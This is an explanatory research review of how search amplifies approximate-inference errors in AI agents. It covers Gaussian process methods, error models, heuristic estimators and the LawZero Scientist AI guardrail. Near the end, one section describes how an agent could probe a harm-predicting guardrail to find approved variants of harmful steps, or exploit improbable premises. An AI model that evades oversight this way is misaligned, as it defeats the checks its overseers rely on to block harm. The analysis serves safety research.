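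Suppose payoffs have a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between settings at distance d is e^(−d²/2). The agent has seen a payoff of 0.5 at one setting, and its approximation has a single bump there. It ranks settings by their mean plus two standard deviations. At distance 3, the exact score is about 2.0, but the approximate score is at most 0.03. An agent using exact scores would explore there, but this one would stay near the setting it knows. It may never find a better action, though it does not choose an overestimated one. The sparse variational method that Burt and colleagues analyzed avoids this flaw because it adds back the variance that the bumps leave out.

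Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, describe a program that plans a series of experiments several steps ahead. It uses a trained network to approximate the posterior after each imagined result, then picks the plan with the highest estimated information gain. They report that its plans yield more information than those of existing methods, so searching over an approximation can improve real choices. However, the network was trained on randomly chosen experiments, and the comparison with other methods doesn't measure how much information was lost to the network's errors on the experiments that the search picked.

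### Strength of the evidence

| Case | Does it isolate computation error from model error? | Did the loss grow with search? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator errors (Lehman and colleagues) | Yes in the cases above, but without measured gaps | Not measured |
| Robot navigation (Thrun and Schwartz) | Mostly; correct values have a known upper limit | In theory, with more actions and especially with longer paths |
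| Roulette (van Hasselt) | Yes; exact values are known | Not varied |
| Atari (*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*) | Partly; experience is also limited | Not shown |
| Inferred rewards (Bajgar and colleagues) | Mostly; the prior is slightly wrong | Not varied |
| Bayesian Q-learning (van der Vaart and colleagues) | No; prior and likelihood are wrong | Not shown |

None of these studies compares several approximations with a known exact posterior while increasing the strength of the search. The roulette and grid-world experiments show that computation error can cause real losses, but not whether an agent that searches harder loses more.

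### The missing experiment

An experiment that fills this gap would not need much computing power:

1. Use a model with 20 yes-or-no unknowns. It has about a million hypotheses, so a program can compute the exact posterior and the exact value of any action by adding up every term.
2. Draw the true hypothesis from the prior and the data from the likelihood.
3. Approximate the posterior with 10, 100 and 1,000 random draws, with a mean-field variational method, and with trained networks of several sizes.
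4. For each approximation, search 10 actions, then 100, and so on up to a million, always adding to the same list.
5. At each stage, record the chosen action's estimated value V̂(â) and exact value V(â), along with the exact value of the best action on the list.
6. Repeat this in thousands of random worlds, because a few rare failures may account for most of the loss.

For a million actions, step 5 takes about 10¹² simple calculations per world. Researchers could do this step in only some of the worlds and compute just V(â), the exact value of the chosen action, in the rest. That would still show whether this value keeps rising, levels off or falls as the search grows, which is the most important result. A search guided by exact values would serve as a control, since the value of its choice can never fall as the list of actions gets longer.

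The experiment should use at least two versions of the utilities, one with a narrow range and one in which a few actions cause enormous losses under improbable hypotheses. It should also include a search that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, because a fixed list can't show what happens when a search adapts to the errors it finds.

The grid worlds of Bajgar and colleagues would make a good second test if the prior matched how the worlds are generated. AVRIL has a setting that moves its posterior from almost no learning to almost complete certainty, so researchers could vary the quality of inference in small steps. They could vary the search separately by limiting how many policies the agent may compare.

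## Can an agent correct for its own inference error by being uncertain about it?

A Q-learning program that values a losing roulette bet at $22 uses that estimate without correcting it. A more careful agent could treat each estimate V̂(a) as evidence about the exact value V(a), much as the original remedy for the optimizer's curse treats an analyst's estimate as evidence about a project. The prior, the likelihood and the data determine V(a), but an agent that doesn't know V(a) can still assign probabilities to its possible values, just as a person who doesn't know the sixth decimal of √101 can assign probabilities to the possible digits. It can put a distribution on the inference error e(a), use Bayes' rule to get the expected value of V(a) given the computed estimates, and rank the actions by that.

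If this distribution is right, the agent is no longer disappointed on average, because the proof for exact inference applies with the computed estimates in place of the data. In the earlier search over a million actions with normal errors of standard deviation 0.5, the agent shrinks the highest estimate from 5.4 to 4.35, which is what the action is worth on average.

Correcting for error improves the choice itself when some estimates are noisier than others. In Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, five are worth $10, with errors of about $2, and five are worth −$20, with errors of about $100. Suppose the agent has a normal prior with mean −$5 and standard deviation $15, and knows how noisy each estimate is. It shrinks an estimate of $12 for a good action to $11.70, and an estimate of $96 for a bad action to about −$3, so it almost always picks a good action.

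The statistician I. J. Good named this attitude "type II rationality" in the 1970s. An agent has it if it maximizes expected utility after allowing for the resources its own thinking uses. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into rational metareasoning, in which an agent treats each possible computation as an action that uses resources and has an expected benefit. For example, an agent might have one action worth exactly 4 and another estimated at 3.5, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The second action has a 31% chance of being worth more than 4, so computing its exact value would raise the agent's expected payoff by 0.20. The agent should do the computation if the resources it uses are worth less than that.

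Probabilistic numerics applies the same approach to numerical methods. A program that solves a set of equations returns a probability distribution over the solution, to show how much error remains because the program stopped early. The best-developed example relevant to this question concerns Gaussian process models of a machine's payoff at each setting.

### Computation-aware Gaussian processes

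Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, start from the fact that an approximate posterior usually ignores how little computing went into it. Their method reports a wider posterior whose variance has two parts:

combined variance = mathematical variance + computational variance.

The mathematical part of the uncertainty would remain even after exact inference, because the data are limited. The computational part remains because the program hasn't finished using the data.

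For example, if a payoff has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the agent has three measurements of it, each with a noise variance of 1, exact inference would leave a variance of 1/4. If the agent has time to process only one measurement, its variance is 1/2. The extra 1/4 is the computational part, which is also the variance of e(a), the difference between the agent's estimate and the exact posterior mean.

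With n measurements, the exact posterior mean is a weighted sum of n curves, one centered on each measurement. Finding the n weights means solving n equations, which takes time proportional to n³. The method of Wenger and colleagues proceeds as follows:

1. Treat the weights as unknown, and give them the distribution they would have if the Gaussian process prior were correct.
2. Choose a direction, which is a list of n numbers that says how much attention each measurement gets in this step.
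3. Compute how far the current weights are from solving the equations along that direction. This takes a few multiplications of a matrix by a vector.
4. Update the distribution over the weights by Bayes' rule, and repeat until the computing time runs out.

The first i steps take about n² × i operations, and after n independent steps the answer is exact. Each part of the variance involves the inverse of a huge matrix, so computing either part alone is impractical. But the inverse cancels when the program adds the two parts, so it can compute their sum with much less work.

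The result is also the exact posterior of an agent that has seen only i weighted sums of the measurements instead of all n. So if the program picks its directions without using the measured payoffs, the proof of no disappointment applies however many settings the agent searches. The agent may still choose a worse setting than an exact agent would, because it has ignored part of the data.

### A bound on the worst case

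Wenger and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't rely on averages. Let ‖h‖ be the norm of the payoff function h (including the noise in its measurements), a number that is large when the function is large or rough by the standards of the prior. Then

|e(a)| ≤ ‖h‖ × (computational standard deviation at a).

A similar bound limits the distance between the estimate and the true payoff, with the combined variance plus the noise variance under the square root. Neither bound can be improved in general, because for every action some function comes arbitrarily close to it. The theorem has several conditions:

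- The norm is finite.
- The covariance function in the prior is fixed in advance.
- If the measurements are noisy, a is not one of the measured settings.
- The approximation belongs to the class that Wenger and colleagues define. Other approximations generally don't satisfy the theorem.

Since ‖h‖ is the same for every action, the bound also holds for the action that a search selects. The agent's regret is at most ‖h‖ times the sum of the computational standard deviations of â and a*.

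But the agent doesn't know ‖h‖, and a random function from a typical Gaussian process prior has an infinite norm with probability one. If we count only M settings (those measured and those available as actions), the norm is typically about √M. With a million settings, the theorem allows errors of up to 1,000 computational standard deviations, although the largest of that many normal errors is only about five standard deviations. So the Bayesian guarantee is far more useful than the worst-case one when the prior is correct.

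### Experiments, scaling and calibration

Wenger and colleagues tested their method on real datasets with 5,287 to 57,247 training points. One version uses the directions of the conjugate gradient method, a standard way of solving large sets of equations. It predicted as well as an existing program based on the same method and used half the computation. Another version uses inducing points, the small set of summary locations in sparse variational methods. With more than a few inducing points, it predicted better than a standard variational method that used the same points, but its computing time grows with n² instead of n. The experiments measured how well the method predicted held-out data, where the model may be wrong, and no agent used the predictions to choose an action.

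In *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024) reduced the amount of computation to grow only in proportion to n. They use directions that each involve only a few measurements, and tune them together with the settings of the prior. Training on 1.8 million points took a few hours on a single graphics processor. They describe the method as never overconfident for fixed settings of the prior, meaning that its variance is at least as large as the exact variance. By contrast, the standard variational method can give almost no uncertainty at an inducing point far from any data.

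An estimate can still be biased when its variance is large enough. If the earlier agent with three measurements processes only the highest one, its variance is still 1/2, double the exact figure, but its estimate is too high by 0.42 on average. This happens because the agent treats the measurement as if it had picked it without regard to its value. The 2024 method also tunes its directions on the measured payoffs, so the proof of no disappointment no longer applies to it. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters for an agent that searches over the results.

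*Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Hegde, Adil and Cockayne, 2025) traces a related problem in the popular conjugate gradient version to the same cause. That version's directions depend on the solution the program is trying to find, but the Bayesian update treats them as if they didn't. In this case the result is too much uncertainty, with estimates usually much closer to the truth than their error bars suggest.

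Hegde and colleagues call a method calibrated if a truth drawn from the prior looks, on average, like a random draw from the distribution the method reports. They prove that a calibrated equation solver gives a calibrated Gaussian process posterior, provided the reported variance doesn't depend on the measured payoffs and the estimated weights are a linear function of those payoffs plus a constant. They build such a method from Gauss–Seidel iteration, which repeatedly goes through the equations, solving them one at a time.

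In 1,000 simulations with a correct prior, a statistical test found no sign of miscalibration in the new method (p = 0.67) but clear signs in the conjugate gradient version (p = 0.008). The new method also passed a test on global temperature data, to which the theorem doesn't apply. However, it has to repeat much of its work for every new set of points. Ignoring constant factors, computing an error bar for one more action takes about n times as much work as with conjugate gradients. This is a serious drawback when there are 10,000 measurements and a million actions to search.

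### Shrinking noisy action values

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, October 2026) applies a correction like Smith and Winkler's to an agent's choice of actions. Reinforcement learning programs repeatedly estimate how much better or worse each action is than the current policy's average, then shift the policy towards the better ones. The paper models the error in each estimate as normal and unbiased, and shrinks the estimate by multiplying it by the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. The program then multiplies each action's current probability by an exponential function of the shrunken estimate and rescales, so an action with a high but very uncertain estimate gains little probability.

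In the most controlled test, the researchers computed exact action values in 20 grid worlds, then added normally distributed noise and gave the program the noise variance. The new rule beat every alternative they tried, including picking the highest estimate and applying the same gradual update without action-specific shrinkage. Choosing by a pessimistic bound didn't help.

The researchers also tested the rule where they had to guess the variances. In 9×9 Go, they assumed a move's variance was inversely proportional to the number of times the search had visited it. The new rule gained 108 Elo points over the original program, or 277 when the network also predicted a value for each move. A lead of 277 points corresponds to winning about 83% of games. In simulated robot control, they used the disagreement between two value networks to estimate the variance, and the rule again improved average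 performance.

These results suggest that even a rough error model can be useful. But the grid test used fresh noise in every round, so no action kept a false advantage for long. We don't know the exact values in the other tests, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from correcting errors at the top of the ranking.

### When the agent misjudges its own error

Yudkowsky doubts that this kind of correction works under a powerful search. In an Arbital article, he warns that a search over many options will favor regions where the AI has "poorly estimated the variance". He argues that the standard remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect variances, so a wide search will find any large flaw in either.

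Suppose exact values have a prior variance of 1, and the agent believes its error on some action has a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is actually 3. If its estimate is 10, the agent multiplies it by 1/(1 + 0.25) and gets 8. It should have multiplied by 1/(1 + 9), which gives 1.

Suppose an agent with this flaw searches over a million actions. It is right about the error's standard deviation on all but 1,000 of them, where the true figure is 3. The highest estimate among those 1,000 is about 10.2, which the agent shrinks to 8.2, while the highest among the other actions is only 4.35 after shrinking. The agent therefore nearly always picks one of the 1,000 and gets an action worth about 1.0. Even with only ten such actions in the million, it would pick one of them about a third of the time.

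The opposite mistake, treating an accurate estimate as very noisy, does less harm. The agent shrinks the estimate too much and passes over the action. It may lose a good option, but the search doesn't select for such cases.

But the agent doesn't need to know which estimates are unreliable. It can assume that some unknown share of its actions have an error of 3, and average over whether each action is one of them. An estimate of 5.4 is then suspicious, because ordinary actions rarely have estimates that high. If the agent knows that 1 action in 1,000 is affected, it assigns a 92% probability to this action being affected. The table shows how the agent performs under different beliefs about this share when the true share is 1 in 1,000.

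| Believed share of unreliable estimates | What the agent expects | What it gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 (correct) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

An agent with the correct belief about how common unreliable estimates are ignores the highest estimates and picks an action with an estimate of about 4. It does reasonably well even if that belief is off by a factor of ten in either direction, so the objection is too strong if it requires the variances to be perfect. But an agent that thinks unreliable estimates are practically impossible does very badly, and it would be hard to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million using ordinary tests alone.

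If the agent assumed large errors everywhere, with a standard deviation of 3 for every action, it would multiply every estimate by 0.1. It would still choose the same unreliable action, though it would correctly expect only 1.0 from it. If it also had a safe alternative worth 2, it would choose that and give up actions worth more than 4. Yudkowsky similarly worries that an AI cautious enough never to underestimate its uncertainty about values might never act, and that its programmers might then switch off the caution in cases that look safe.

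A misjudged variance also undermines metareasoning. Suppose an agent estimates the value of its leading action at 4 and has a safe alternative worth 3.5. If the agent thinks the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 1, checking the estimate is worth 0.20. If it thinks the standard deviation is 0.1, checking is worth less than one hundred-millionth, so it won't check, no matter how wrong the estimate is.

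### Does the regress end?

The agent also has to compute its error model, and that computation can go wrong. It could add a model of the errors in the error model, then a model of the errors in that one. Would these extra models help?

The agent can subtract ê(a), its estimate of its own inference error e(a), from V̂(a), which leaves an error of e(a) − ê(a). If each correction leaves at most 30% of the previous error for every action, an error limit of 5 falls to 1.5 after one correction, 0.45 after two and 0.135 after three. The limit on regret is twice the error limit, so three corrections reduce both by 97%. The agent can stop when the likely benefit of another correction doesn't justify the computation.

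The condition has to hold for the actions that a search might pick, not just on average over all actions. In the example with 1,000 unreliable estimates, shrinking reduces the average squared error over all million actions from 0.26 to 0.21, but the chosen action is still overestimated by 7.2, down from 9.2. The search also runs again after each correction, so it can move to an action for which the correction is wrong.

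Each correction also needs information that the earlier ones didn't use. The village planner whose variational approximation leaves out the sacred grove values felling at 7.33 instead of 2.6. If the planner uses the same approximation to estimate the size of this error, the estimate will be zero, and further layers will give the same result. A sampler that has never left one region of the posterior likewise can't detect what it has missed elsewhere. A slower program that starts from different hypotheses might find the grove, but the improvement would then come from better inference. The extra layer of uncertainty would only have helped the planner decide that running the slower program was worth the extra computation.

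For some methods, the regress ends at the first level. With independent posterior samples and bounded utilities, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error without any further estimate. In the computation-aware Gaussian process with directions fixed in advance, we can derive the exact distribution of the error from the prior, which we have taken as correct. Neither approach is available for a neural network that outputs action values, because nobody can derive the distribution of its errors from the prior and the training procedure. An agent that uses such a network has to learn its error model from examples, and examples of the errors that matter most are rare.

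Russell and Wefald faced the same regress, since deciding what to compute is also a computation. They stopped it with simple approximations, such as valuing each computation as if the agent would act right after it. This is a sensible way to save time, but it doesn't protect the agent against an unreliable estimate that looks reliable.

### Calibration and logical induction

Designers could ask for estimates with no predictable error instead of modeling the error. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski asks for calibration, meaning that nobody can systematically improve the estimates by moving them up or down according to their size. If actions with an estimate of 8 turn out to be worth 1 on average, a calibrated learner will eventually stop reporting 8 for them. Demski thinks this largely solves regressional Goodhart, the tendency of high estimates to be too high. He doesn't think it solves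 extremal Goodhart, because a learner may have had very few extreme values to learn from.

An estimator calibrated at every level, including the highest, would protect an agent that draws many actions at random and picks the one with the highest estimate. Among actions with an estimate of 8, for example, the average exact value would be 8. But a test on random actions seldom reaches the highest levels, so it gives little evidence of calibration there.

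The agent can get better evidence by keeping a record of its past winners. In the example above, it expects 8.2 and gets an action worth about 1. If it recomputes the values of a few winners with a slower, exact method, it will soon notice that its searches produce inflated estimates. The record becomes less relevant when the agent starts to search more widely, and it doesn't include kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

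Demski mentions logical induction as a method with good calibration properties. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities act as prices in a market. A logical inductor sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Traders could profit from a predictable bias in the prices, so such a bias can't last forever.

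This could in principle cover selected actions. A trader could bet against whichever action wins each search, which is an easy rule to compute. If winners were persistently overpriced and proofs of their exact values arrived soon enough, the trader would keep making money until the prices fell. But the guarantee holds only in the limit. It doesn't bound how many bad choices the agent will make first, and one of them could be a disaster. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

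### Heuristic estimators

Logical induction gives weight to methods that have done well so far. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, instead want an estimator that relies on arguments about the particular quantity being estimated. It would take a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, which can fall short of a proof, and return a best guess, written G(Y | Π).

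One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any of the digits are known, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings it back to 90, and after all 20 proofs it is exactly 78. The estimator shouldn't be able to predict whether the next digit will raise or lower its estimate.

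Christiano and colleagues turn this into two properties. The first is iterated estimation. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

The estimator's current estimate equals its prediction of the estimate it would produce after considering more arguments. An agent that reports the highest of many raw sample averages violates the spirit of this rule, because it could predict that more computation would lower the reported value.

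The second property is error orthogonality. For any two expressions X and Y, and any sets of arguments Π₁ and Π₂ that are both part of Π,

G( [Y − G(Y | Π)] × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

Here the estimator expects the error in its estimate of Y to be uncorrelated with its estimate of any other quantity X. If it expected a correlation, adding some multiple of its estimate of X would improve its estimate of Y.

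This comes close to what a searching agent needs. Let Y be the value of some action, and let X be 1 if that action has the highest estimate and 0 otherwise. If the estimator can compute X correctly, and we ignore the circularity of an estimate that depends on its own rank, error orthogonality implies that the estimator expects no overestimation of the winner. But the estimator's expectation could be wrong. Christiano and colleagues also point out that an estimator might satisfy iterated estimation just by recognizing questions about its own later estimates and repeating its current one.

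They therefore tried an objective version, which requires errors to average out over a known distribution of problems. An estimator is "self-accurate" if its error is uncorrelated with its estimate over that distribution. This doesn't protect a selected action, even if the error also averages zero:

| Share of actions | Estimate | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| About half | 1 | 1.011 |
| About half | −1 | −1.009 |
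| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0 |

The errors in this table average zero and, apart from rounding, are uncorrelated with the estimates. A search over a million actions will still choose one that has an estimate of 10 and is worth nothing, although about half a million others are worth 1.011. To rule this out, the errors would have to average zero within the group of actions with the highest estimates.

The objective version is also hard to achieve. Christiano and colleagues prove that, for the expected product of several related normal variables, computing an accurate estimator of a simple linear form is #P-hard, so almost certainly no efficient algorithm exists. For the permanent of a matrix, they found an accurate estimator, but it sometimes gives negative answers for matrices whose permanent must be positive. They conclude that this approach is unlikely to succeed and leave open which formal property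 an estimator should satisfy instead.

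## Does inference improve as fast as search?

An agent that gets more computing power can use it to search more actions or to estimate each action's value more accurately. If it only searches more, it will overestimate the value of the action it selects by a larger margin. An agent that uses all the extra power for estimation still considers few actions and may never find a good one. Whether more capable agents lose more to inference error therefore depends on how they divide the extra power between search and estimation, and on how much that power improves their estimates.

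Suppose the actions' exact values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each action's utility varies normally across hypotheses with a standard deviation of 10. If the agent estimates each action's value by averaging its utility over N fresh hypotheses, the errors have a standard deviation of 10/√N. The table shows the agent's results with a budget of a million utility calculations.

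| Actions searched | Hypotheses per action | Estimate of chosen action | Its exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 48.9 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The division in the third row is close to the best possible. With a budget a million times larger, the best division is about 600 million actions with 1,700 hypotheses each. Nearly all the extra power goes into search, and the number of hypotheses per action little more than triples. Even so, overestimation falls from 0.63 to 0.34, regret (compared with the best action searched) falls from 0.30 to 0.17, and the chosen action's exact value rises to 5.8. So inference doesn't have to improve as fast as search in this case, but the agent still has to devote some of its budget to it. If it used the whole larger budget on single-hypothesis estimates, it would expect a value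 of about 71 from its choice and get 0.7.

### The case that inference keeps up

Sampling error shrinks in a known way as the agent computes more. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues more broadly that trained networks can converge to the true posterior with more computing power and no new data. The extra power could make the system safer, whereas most catastrophic scenarios get worse as AI becomes more powerful.

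Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, explain why improving inference would not require new data. In their proposed design, Scientist AI, one component generates theories that explain the data, and a second, a neural network, answers questions by approximating an average over those theories. The theories can generate as many simulated training cases as computing power allows. Similarly, the rules of Go fit on one page, and AlphaGo became superhuman by playing against itself under those rules instead of relying on a limited supply of human games.

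One proposal is to use GFlowNets, a method that trains a network to sample hypotheses with probability proportional to a given score, here the prior times the likelihood. If the training loss is exactly zero, the network samples from the exact posterior.

The loss has to be zero for every hypothesis, but training measures it only on the hypotheses it visits. In a simple version, the program computes ln q(θ) − ln(prior × likelihood) and penalizes differences in this quantity between hypotheses. If q exactly copies one of two equally probable clusters and ignores the other, the quantity is the same for every hypothesis q draws, so the measured loss is zero even though half of the posterior is missing. Training can also use hypotheses that q did not draw, which helps, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that only trying every theory would guarantee that the network has found all the probable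 ones. Their convergence claim describes the limit of unlimited computing power and does not quantify the error when computing power is finite.

Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic about such problems, accepts part of the optimistic case. His Arbital article distinguishes the formal target that designers give an AI, the AI's current estimate of that target, and what people truly value. He expects the estimate to approach the target as the AI learns and reasons better, which tends to remove overestimates. He thinks the lasting danger is that the target itself is wrong. In his example, designers define human values by reference to human brains. An advanced AI scans a brain, concludes that giving people heroin best satisfies the definition, and no longer treats their protests as evidence.

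That is an error in the model, which we have ruled out by assumption. So if the target is right, Yudkowsky expects the problem to shrink. But in the same article he predicts that a more powerful AI will search a larger space and find smaller loopholes, and he doesn't say which trend is faster.

### How hard can inference be?

Results from complexity theory suggest that accurate inference can require a lot of computation. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, which describe a joint distribution by stating how each variable depends on a few others. A fast method that worked for every such network would also solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too, even if the computed probability may be off by any fixed amount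 below 0.5.

We can see why from an example. Take a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables, and suppose nobody knows whether any setting of them makes it true. A machine flips a fair coin to set each variable, another to turn a switch on or off, and n + 7 spare coins. An alarm sounds in two cases:

- The switch is on and the formula is true.
- The switch is off and all the spare coins land heads.

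Once the agent hears the alarm, the switch is certainly off if no setting makes the formula true, and on with probability at least 128/129 if any setting does. An action with utility 1 when the switch is on and 0 when it is off therefore has an expected utility of either 0 or more than 0.99, so any estimate within 0.49 of the exact value would show whether the formula can be true.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of actions, because that finding counts draws from the exact posterior. Here, if the formula can be true, a single such draw would almost certainly contain a setting that makes it true, so the hard part is obtaining the draw. An agent could run the machine's simulation until the alarm sounds, but with 100 variables and only one setting that works, this takes about 10³⁰ runs.

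The theorems are about the worst case. If the variables of a network form a tree, exact inference is fast, and programs routinely solve practical formulas with many thousands of variables. The results of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby don't show how often an ordinary agent will face a posterior that is hard to compute. They also don't imply that errors will be overestimates, and a search doesn't favor actions whose values are underestimated.

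An optimizer can't steer toward the hard cases if all actions depend on the same posterior and their utilities are easy to compute, because one good set of draws makes all the estimates accurate. It can if each action requires solving a separate inference problem. Suppose an agent is choosing among contracts, and the payoffs of some depend on formulas like the one above. The best contract it can evaluate is worth 0.4, and its program assigns 0.5 to any contract it fails to resolve in time, so the agent will pick an unresolved one. This is a good choice if half of the unresolved contracts are worth 1 and the rest nothing. If only one in 100 is worth 1, the agent gives up 0.4 for an average of 0.01. An optimizer will therefore steer toward hard cases if its program overvalues them as a group, which designers could discover by resolving a few of them with a slower method.

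Another party can deliberately steer the agent toward questions it lacks the computing power to answer. For example, someone could multiply two large secret primes, show the agent the product, and offer a bet on a binary digit of the smaller prime. Odds of 50:50 are about right for a random bet of this kind, but not for one that someone offers because they know the answer. More computing power would help the agent only until the other party switched to longer primes.

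### Is any remaining error enough?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a trained model never fully satisfies its objective. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

- Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent the best possible function.
- Estimation error arises because training uses a finite sample of cases.
- Optimization error arises because training doesn't find the best settings for that sample.

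The optimization error can be negative, although the paper states that none of the three errors can be. This happens when stopping training early produces a network that does better on new cases than the one that fits the training sample best. The total error can't be negative, however, and some error will almost certainly remain in practice.

If the model is correct, designers can reduce all three parts by using more compute to enlarge the network, simulate more cases and train for longer. The error will never reach zero, but a small uniform bound on it is enough to keep the loss small.

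Maier and colleagues draw on work by El-Mhamdi and others, in which the harm from strong optimization depends on how heavy-tailed the discrepancy between proxy and goal is. They don't claim that every discrepancy is fatal, but they call the harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can write down what people want as a formula, so designers can't measure the discrepancy, which can grow in many directions.

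This argument is much weaker for inference error. The exact value V(a) is precisely defined, so designers can often recompute it more accurately for the actions a search picks. If utilities are bounded, the errors can be bounded too. The paper's remedy is to limit optimization, for example by stopping training early or using a smaller model. For a network that approximates a posterior, either step would usually increase the inference error, so the limit would have to apply to the search over actions instead.

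### What LawZero's predictor guarantees

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing the Scientist AI design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety argument for the design's question-answering component, the Predictor. The Predictor takes a question in ordinary language and returns a probability that approximates the exact posterior. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely an action or answer is to cause harm, and blocks it if the estimate is too high.

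The paper assumes the convergence most relevant here, which is that as training continues, the Predictor's error falls below a shrinking margin on all but a vanishing share of the questions it receives in use. From this the paper proves that unfounded confidence becomes rare. For example, the Predictor would seldom put the probability of harm below 1% when the exact posterior probability is above 2%. The result only limits how often such errors occur, and the paper notes that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions.

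The main safety theorem is about which Predictor training will produce:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm above a threshold. R_shell is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, under the distribution from which training starts. C_bad is the factor by which training can increase that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

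Bengio and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that both numbers are small. They consider harms that would require the Predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions, which few Predictors would do by chance. Training never rewards the Predictor for the real-world effects of its answers, so training doesn't directly favor dangerous answers.

This is an argument against a Predictor that develops its own goals. The paper excludes uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also excludes adversarial questions and the safety of agents that use the Predictor.

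Such an agent could supply the coordination itself. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves one in a million harmful actions, with no pattern to its mistakes. A fixed plan of 20 harmful steps, each of which needs approval, would have a 10⁻¹²⁰ chance of passing. But if each step has many interchangeable versions, and the agent can see which ones the Predictor approves, it can find an approved version of each step separately, in about 20 million tries overall.

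The theorem would still be true if an agent like this used the Predictor, but it might be useless. Almost any Predictor with scattered errors could then count as dangerous, which would bring R_shell close to 1. The convergence assumption would also become much stronger, because it would have to hold for questions the agent asks because the Predictor gets them wrong.

In his post on the guardrail, Bengio had listed as an open problem how to make sure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Bengio and colleagues suggest defences in their 2025 paper but don't prove that they work. The guardrail could use a stricter threshold when its estimate is uncertain. It could also reason for longer about a suspicious question, and generate new training cases on the spot to close the gap an attacker is using.

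Another suggestion is to reject questions whose premise is almost impossible. The probability of harm given a premise is P(harm and premise) / P(premise). If the premise has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and leads to harm half of the time, the numerator is 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and an error of that size can change the answer from 50% to zero. An agent could try to exploit this by describing its plan in very improbable terms. But a detailed description of a harmless plan can be just as improbable, so a strict rule may block useful plans too. The 2026 paper leaves defences against adversarial questions to future work.

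### Comparing the growth rates

How an agent's losses change with its computing power depends on the kind of approximation it uses.

| Approximation | Effect of more computing on the error | Does more search eventually win? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior samples, bounded utility | Falls as 1/√N | No, if N grows faster than the logarithm of the number of actions |
| Variational, with a fixed family and bounded utility | Levels off at a permanent bias | Only up to a fixed maximum loss |
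| Learned network, worst-case error unknown | Average error falls; the worst may not | Possibly; it depends on how fast rare large errors disappear |

With exact samples, the agent can search a very large number of actions even if N stays fixed. The 95,600 hypotheses that keep errors within 1% of the utility range for a million actions would keep them within 10% for about 10⁸²⁸ actions. The difficulty is getting exact samples.

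With a fixed variational family, a larger search can find actions for which the bias is worse. But unless the new actions widen the range of possible utilities, the regret can't exceed 2R × TV, where R is that range and TV is the total variation distance from the exact posterior. If R is 10 and TV is 0.3, the limit is 6, which may be most of the utility at stake. Designers have to use a richer family to lower this limit.

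A learned network is the hardest case to predict. Suppose it greatly overestimates a share p of all actions, and that p falls as T^(−β), where T is the computing power used for training. A search over n random actions will find about np of these overestimated actions. If p starts at one in a billion and n at a million, the search has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. Suppose training and search then both grow by a factor of a million. If β is 1.5, the chance falls to one in a million. If β is 0.5, the search will find one such action on average and will probably choose it whenever it does. In this model, if β is below 1, the search will eventually find overestimated actions unless training grows faster than search.

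Nobody knows β for a network of this kind. Bengio and colleagues' convergence assumption allows any positive value, and ordinary tests can't measure a p of one in a billion. A search that follows the network's gradient may also find these actions in far fewer than 1/p steps, which would give search a greater advantage. An agent that runs its own network can respond by searching less. The designers of a guardrail can train their network for longer, but they may have no control over how hard an outside agent searches for the network's errors.

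## Which ways of choosing an action limit the damage?

An agent that can't remove its inference errors can still change how it uses its estimates. Re-evaluating the top-scoring action on fresh samples and using a model of the error to shrink estimates both improve the estimates, but the agent still takes whichever action scores highest. It could instead penalize actions whose estimates may be far off, pick at random from a group of good actions, or refuse any action that would do harm under a plausible hypothesis.

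### Pessimistic choice

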